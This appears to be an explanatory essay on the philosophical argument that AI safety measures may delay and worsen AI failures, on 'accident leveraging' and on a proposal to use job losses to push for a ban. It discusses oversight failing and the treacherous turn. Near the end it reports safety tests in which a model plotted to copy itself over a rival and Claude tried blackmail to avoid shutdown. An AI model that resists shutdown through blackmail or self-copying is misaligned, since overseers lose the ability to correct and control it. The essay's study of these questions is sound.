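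The paper gives its own examples of a fall that changes what happens later. In one footnote, a high fall inspires the climber's mother to save hundreds of other climbers, which a low fall would not have done. In another, Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who hopes that the first failure with safety will be bad enough to end climbing forever, while a failure without safety would be too mild to do so. They call this hope "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

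There is also a problem that has nothing to do with learning. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI does not automatically lose its power after a disaster. Suppose that AI gains one unit of power each year, and that a disaster does damage equal to the square of its power. The table gives the total damage over 50 years, with a disaster every ten years if people withhold safety measures and a single disaster in year 50 if they provide them. (The numbers are invented.)

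| | Without safety | With safety |
|---|---|---|
| Power returns to zero after each disaster | 500 | 2,500 |
| Power keeps growing | 5,500 | 2,500 |

If every disaster sent AI back to the beginning, frequent small disasters would do less damage than one big one. But if AI keeps gaining power, withholding safety measures adds four disasters without making the one in year 50 any less bad. An early failure is worth having only if it holds AI back or makes it safer afterwards.

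### What would an early accident change?

A simple comparison, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, shows how much an early accident would have to achieve. Suppose the accident would cost L and has a chance r of averting a later catastrophe that would cost H. A safety measure would prevent the accident and has a chance s of averting the catastrophe, perhaps because the research behind it also makes later systems safer. The expected harm is L + (1 − r)H without the measure and (1 − s)H with it. Withholding the measure is therefore better only if

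r − s > L/H.

If the accident would kill 10,000 people and the catastrophe 1,000,000, r must exceed s by more than one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a difference of just over one in 800,000 is enough. So when the catastrophe is very large, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the accident or the safety measure is more likely to prevent it. If the measure is at least as likely to prevent it, the measure is the better choice, because it also saves the 10,000 people the accident would kill.

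It is easy to miss r and s in the climber case because the case ends when the climber falls. A low fall rules out a higher one, so r is 1, and chalk cannot prevent a fall, so s is 0. With those values, withholding chalk is better whenever a low fall is less bad than a high one. For AI, r and s are empirical quantities that nobody has measured, and they may vary from one accident or safety measure to another.

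r could be low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI that can match people at most tasks, in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so fear of it does not change whether they race. A limited disaster would then do little to slow them down, and might even speed them up if each trusted itself more than its rival. It would help only if it were severe enough to lead to new rules, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause.

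On the other hand, an early warning leaves more time to act. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) thinks that any warnings had better come early in AI development, other things equal. But he cautions that people may respond with "band-aids" that correct how a system behaves without changing the goals that caused the problem. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) similarly says that organisations that go on working as before after a failure may not have learned from it at all.

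A warning can also come without any deaths. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as one possible warning, an AI that tries and fails to do something its developers did not intend. It also asks whether researchers could create convincing warnings in controlled conditions, and which warnings would matter to decision-makers. Aviation and nuclear power already have systems for reporting and investigating incidents, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on adapting them to AI accidents and near misses. If a safety measure turned an accident into a near miss, and people investigated it properly, they could learn much of the same lesson without the deaths.

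## How the argument was received and developed

The preprint drew a few short comments on an online forum about AI risk, and published discussion has been sparse since. One commenter, who had proposed alignment methods (ways of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), called the argument an excellent point and admitted that those methods were vulnerable to it. The thread also included the remark that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. If so, withholding such methods would not slow them down. But the anti-safety argument requires only that they fail sooner, while their systems are weaker.

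Another commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The complaint has some force, because anyone who accepts Comparison needs little more than Getting Worse to reach the conclusion. The climber example shows how the premises could all be true together, but it takes separate evidence to show that they are true of AI.

### Why a pause is not chalk

A third comment, based on a quick skim, objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the measure that many people worried about extinction want most. Unlike chalk, which lets the climber go higher, a pause keeps her where she is. If the pause holds, AI stops gaining power, so Comparison is false and the argument gives no reason to oppose the pause.

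Near the end of the paper, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list policies that might follow from their argument, including a ban on some kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, and a shift away from some kinds of safety work. They leave open how these policies should work.

The argument has more force against a pause that lets some AI progress continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for global enforcement and for a stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. But it describes how more efficient algorithms could make up for limits on hardware, until even ordinary consumer computers were dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a fixed amount of computing power would achieve after five years what would take 243 times as much today. If the agreement then collapsed, AI could gain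 power very quickly, and the first failure might be worse than if nobody had paused.

### Replies the paper left open

The same commenter thought the climber a poor match for Yudkowsky's proposals. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne contrast their gradual climb with the sudden arrival he expects. They also contrast their argument with Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which they describe as the claim that continued technological development will probably produce something capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether a catastrophe will happen, while the anti-safety argument is about how delay changes its size. They say that both writers overlook the "larger decision-theoretic puzzle". This is hardly an oversight on Yudkowsky's part, since the puzzle depends on a gradual climb and he expects a sudden arrival.

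The paper ends by listing several replies that the three philosophers have not explored. Extremely powerful AI might be impossible, people might choose not to build it, or humanity might die out first for another reason. None of these would rule out an AI failure that kills 10,000 people, which may take much less power than causing extinction. But the first two would limit how much worse a later failure could be, and so weaken Getting Worse.

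A more radical reply is that nobody knows enough about future AI to assign probabilities to its failures. This would undermine Getting Worse and Comparison, which are both about expected values. It would not affect the original climb, where withholding the chalk is better in every case. It would also be a poor defence of safety work, because without those probabilities nobody could say that safety measures reduce the expected harm either.

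Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also mention combining replies, which looks more promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a later one does 3. A measure that postpones failure but has a 40% chance of preventing it altogether leaves an expected damage of 1.8. One that postpones failure and halves the damage leaves 1.5. Both figures are higher than 1, so neither measure is worth having. But a measure that does both leaves only 0.9, so weak forms of Optimism and Mitigation can succeed together even when neither is enough alone.

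Dung and Mai, in one of the few papers to cite the argument, use only its point about bottlenecks. They want developers to combine techniques with different weaknesses, keep others in reserve in case conditions change, and proceed more cautiously if the available techniques turn out to fail together. These recommendations do not address the worry that extra layers of protection might postpone a failure and make it worse.

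### Four ways to survive

Two of the three philosophers took the idea further in *AI Survival Stories*. In that paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne no longer assume that failure is certain. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and describe four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
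- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have that goal.

On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the chance of doom is the product of their chances of failing. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of doom is about 66%.

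In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation as reasons to doubt that oversight can work for thousands of years. They add that successful oversight may undermine itself. As long as AI systems stay safe, researchers will go on making them more powerful, and nothing guarantees that the more powerful ones will be safe too. The climber in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" was going up anyway and only wanted help, whereas in this version safety is part of why people keep developing more powerful AI.

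### The city that was saved

A ban would avoid these problems but would be hard to achieve. People disagree about whether the danger is real, AI is profitable, and each developer expects its rivals to keep building it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". They think an accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give governments an obvious thing to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it.

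If an accident might lead humanity to ban further AI development, preventing accidents could remove the chance of a ban. The Crucial Scenario illustrates this. In 2030, an AI system becomes capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from advancing. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity.

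They conclude that much safety research has a "hidden opportunity cost", because it lowers the chance of a ban. They therefore argue that people who take the possibility of a ban seriously should consider not only preventing accidents but also accident leveraging, their term for working to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban on dangerous research.

This is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2024 paper. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argued from their premises that people should not provide AI safety. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne claim only that preventing accidents has a downside, which the benefits may outweigh, and they deny that this means people should let any given accident happen. The harm they describe comes from losing a political opportunity, rather than from giving AI time to become more powerful before it fails. Their claim can therefore be true even if failure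 is not certain, but it depends on accidents leading to bans.

The Crucial Scenario is also less troubling for accident prevention than it first appears. An AI almost destroying a city is a near-accident, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think near-accidents might be enough to produce a ban. People in their scenario failed to use a dramatic warning that they could have publicised without losing the city. Preventing an accident has a hidden downside mainly when nobody learns how close the accident came.

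Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same concern to regulation. Under a licensing system, a company must show that its AI is safe before releasing it. Under a liability system, it can release the AI but must pay for any harm. They suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. They also want people to hold the whole industry responsible for an accident, not just a few bad actors.

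These two recommendations are in tension, since a liability case normally singles out the company that caused the harm. Liability also discourages accidents by making them expensive, so on this reasoning it becomes less attractive the more accidents it prevents. Licensing could produce warnings too, because a regulator that tests a system before release may find a dangerous capability and publicize it before anyone gets hurt.

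*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats liability as one of the new rules through which a disaster might slow the race, along with windfall clauses that would make the winner share its profits. On this account, campaigners would demand liability after an accident, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see a reason to have it in place before one.

### Do accidents stop technologies?

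The harm done by preventing accidents depends on how often accidents lead to bans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect accidents to be common but rarely large enough to persuade people that a ban is needed. To lead to a ban, an accident must also be clearly caused by an AI system, and it must not look like something developers could fix with a small change. They mention that people who want a ban might fake an accident, though real warnings would be harder to believe if the fake were exposed.

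Leveraging could be most useful after small accidents that people would otherwise ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that a small accident has a 60% chance of happening and a 5% chance of leading to a ban if it does, while a huge one has a 2% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leading to a ban if it does. The small accident then contributes 3 percentage points to the chance of a ban, and the huge one 1.8. A campaign that raised the small accident's chance of causing a ban from 5% to 15% would add 6 points, more than the huge accident contributes in total.

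If larger accidents are more likely to lead to bans, that is also a problem for the earlier paper, because the hope that a worse first failure would end AI development is then less naive than Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne thought.

*AI Survival Stories* gives mixed historical evidence on whether societies restrict or abandon technologies that cause harm. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it much harder to build reactors. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, even though it injured no one. But air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet cars keep getting bigger and governments have not systematically banned the machines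 that pollute.

The favourable cases are weaker than they look, because in both industries an accident may have hastened a decline that had other causes. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships when the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Two new reactors have also started up in Georgia since 2023, although at an existing plant. AI is growing quickly and has no obvious substitute, so it may be harder to stop.

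Still, the examples suggest that the number of deaths is not the most important factor. The *Hindenburg* killed 36 people and Three Mile Island killed none, while air pollution kills about 7 million people every year, 700 times the 10,000 deaths that count as an AI failure in the 2024 paper. The accidents that held back a technology were sudden, visible and easy to blame on it. An AI accident with those features might lead to a ban without being a failure in the paper's sense. That would make accident leveraging more promising, but a handful of cases cannot establish it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists historical studies of warning shots, and of what makes the response to them effective, among the research still needed.

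Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that none of these lessons has held back a technology for a thousand years, the sort of period their argument is about. A shorter ban could still be useful if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Safety tests have already produced some warnings about AI. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe one leading model that plotted to replace a competing model with a copy of itself, and note that Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent a shutdown. They cite these results as evidence that alignment is still unsolved. No government responded to the results by banning more powerful AI, which is weak evidence that warnings don't lead to bans. But the results fall far below the original paper's threshold for failure, and people may react very differently to an accident outside a test.

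### Job losses instead of accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, agree that preventing accidents might make a ban less likely, but they object to accident leveraging. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen and may not be necessary. They also think accidents are unreliable warnings, because companies that profit from AI could dismiss a small one as a technical glitch, and a huge one might come too late for anyone to regain control.

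They worry most that there may be no warning. A dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to act against people, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Accident leveraging would then have no earlier accidents to use. This would also be a problem for the anti-safety argument, which requires an early period in which failures happen and do less harm.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, they argue, labour movements around the world might unite to demand a ban on advanced AI research. Gradual change would not do this, because workers would find new jobs or blame themselves for failing to keep up. So they suggest that people worried about AI might, for a time, have reason to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

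Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this strategy is ethically dubious and could backfire. Mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Workers are also unlikely to follow campaigners who did nothing to protect their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred consider having one group speed up automation and another organise the backlash, but recognise that this might be self-defeating if the public found out.

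Their moral defence is that people generally accept automation as a permissible way of harming workers, largely because it promises to benefit almost everyone in the long run. This defence does not fit their plan very well, because they want the job losses to lead to a ban on advanced AI, and a lasting ban would prevent many of those benefits.

In their reply to critics, published on 25 December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that accident leveraging involves only working hard for a ban once an accident has happened, not causing one. They also say that it does not involve allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, which typically applies to someone who is expected to give aid and knows that they could have prevented the accident. They grant that leveraging may still make accidents more likely.

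This is a good defence of campaigning after an accident, which need not make accidents more likely. It is a less convincing defence of choosing liability over licensing on the grounds that liability prevents fewer accidents. A council might install a weak guardrail on a bridge because a fatal crash would build support for a better bridge. The council would not cause the crash and could not know who would die, but most people would still blame it.

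Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that job losses would lead to a lasting ban. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. A small exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that Cappelen and colleagues trace to worries about automation. Rapid automation could even make a ban harder, because AI is harder to give up the more an economy depends on it.

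They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. If Europe banned AI development after mass protests, the United States and China could carry on and grow richer, which would tempt Europe to abandon its ban. Accident leveraging faces much the same difficulty, because even if an accident in one country frightened the whole world, each government would still have to trust the others to stop.
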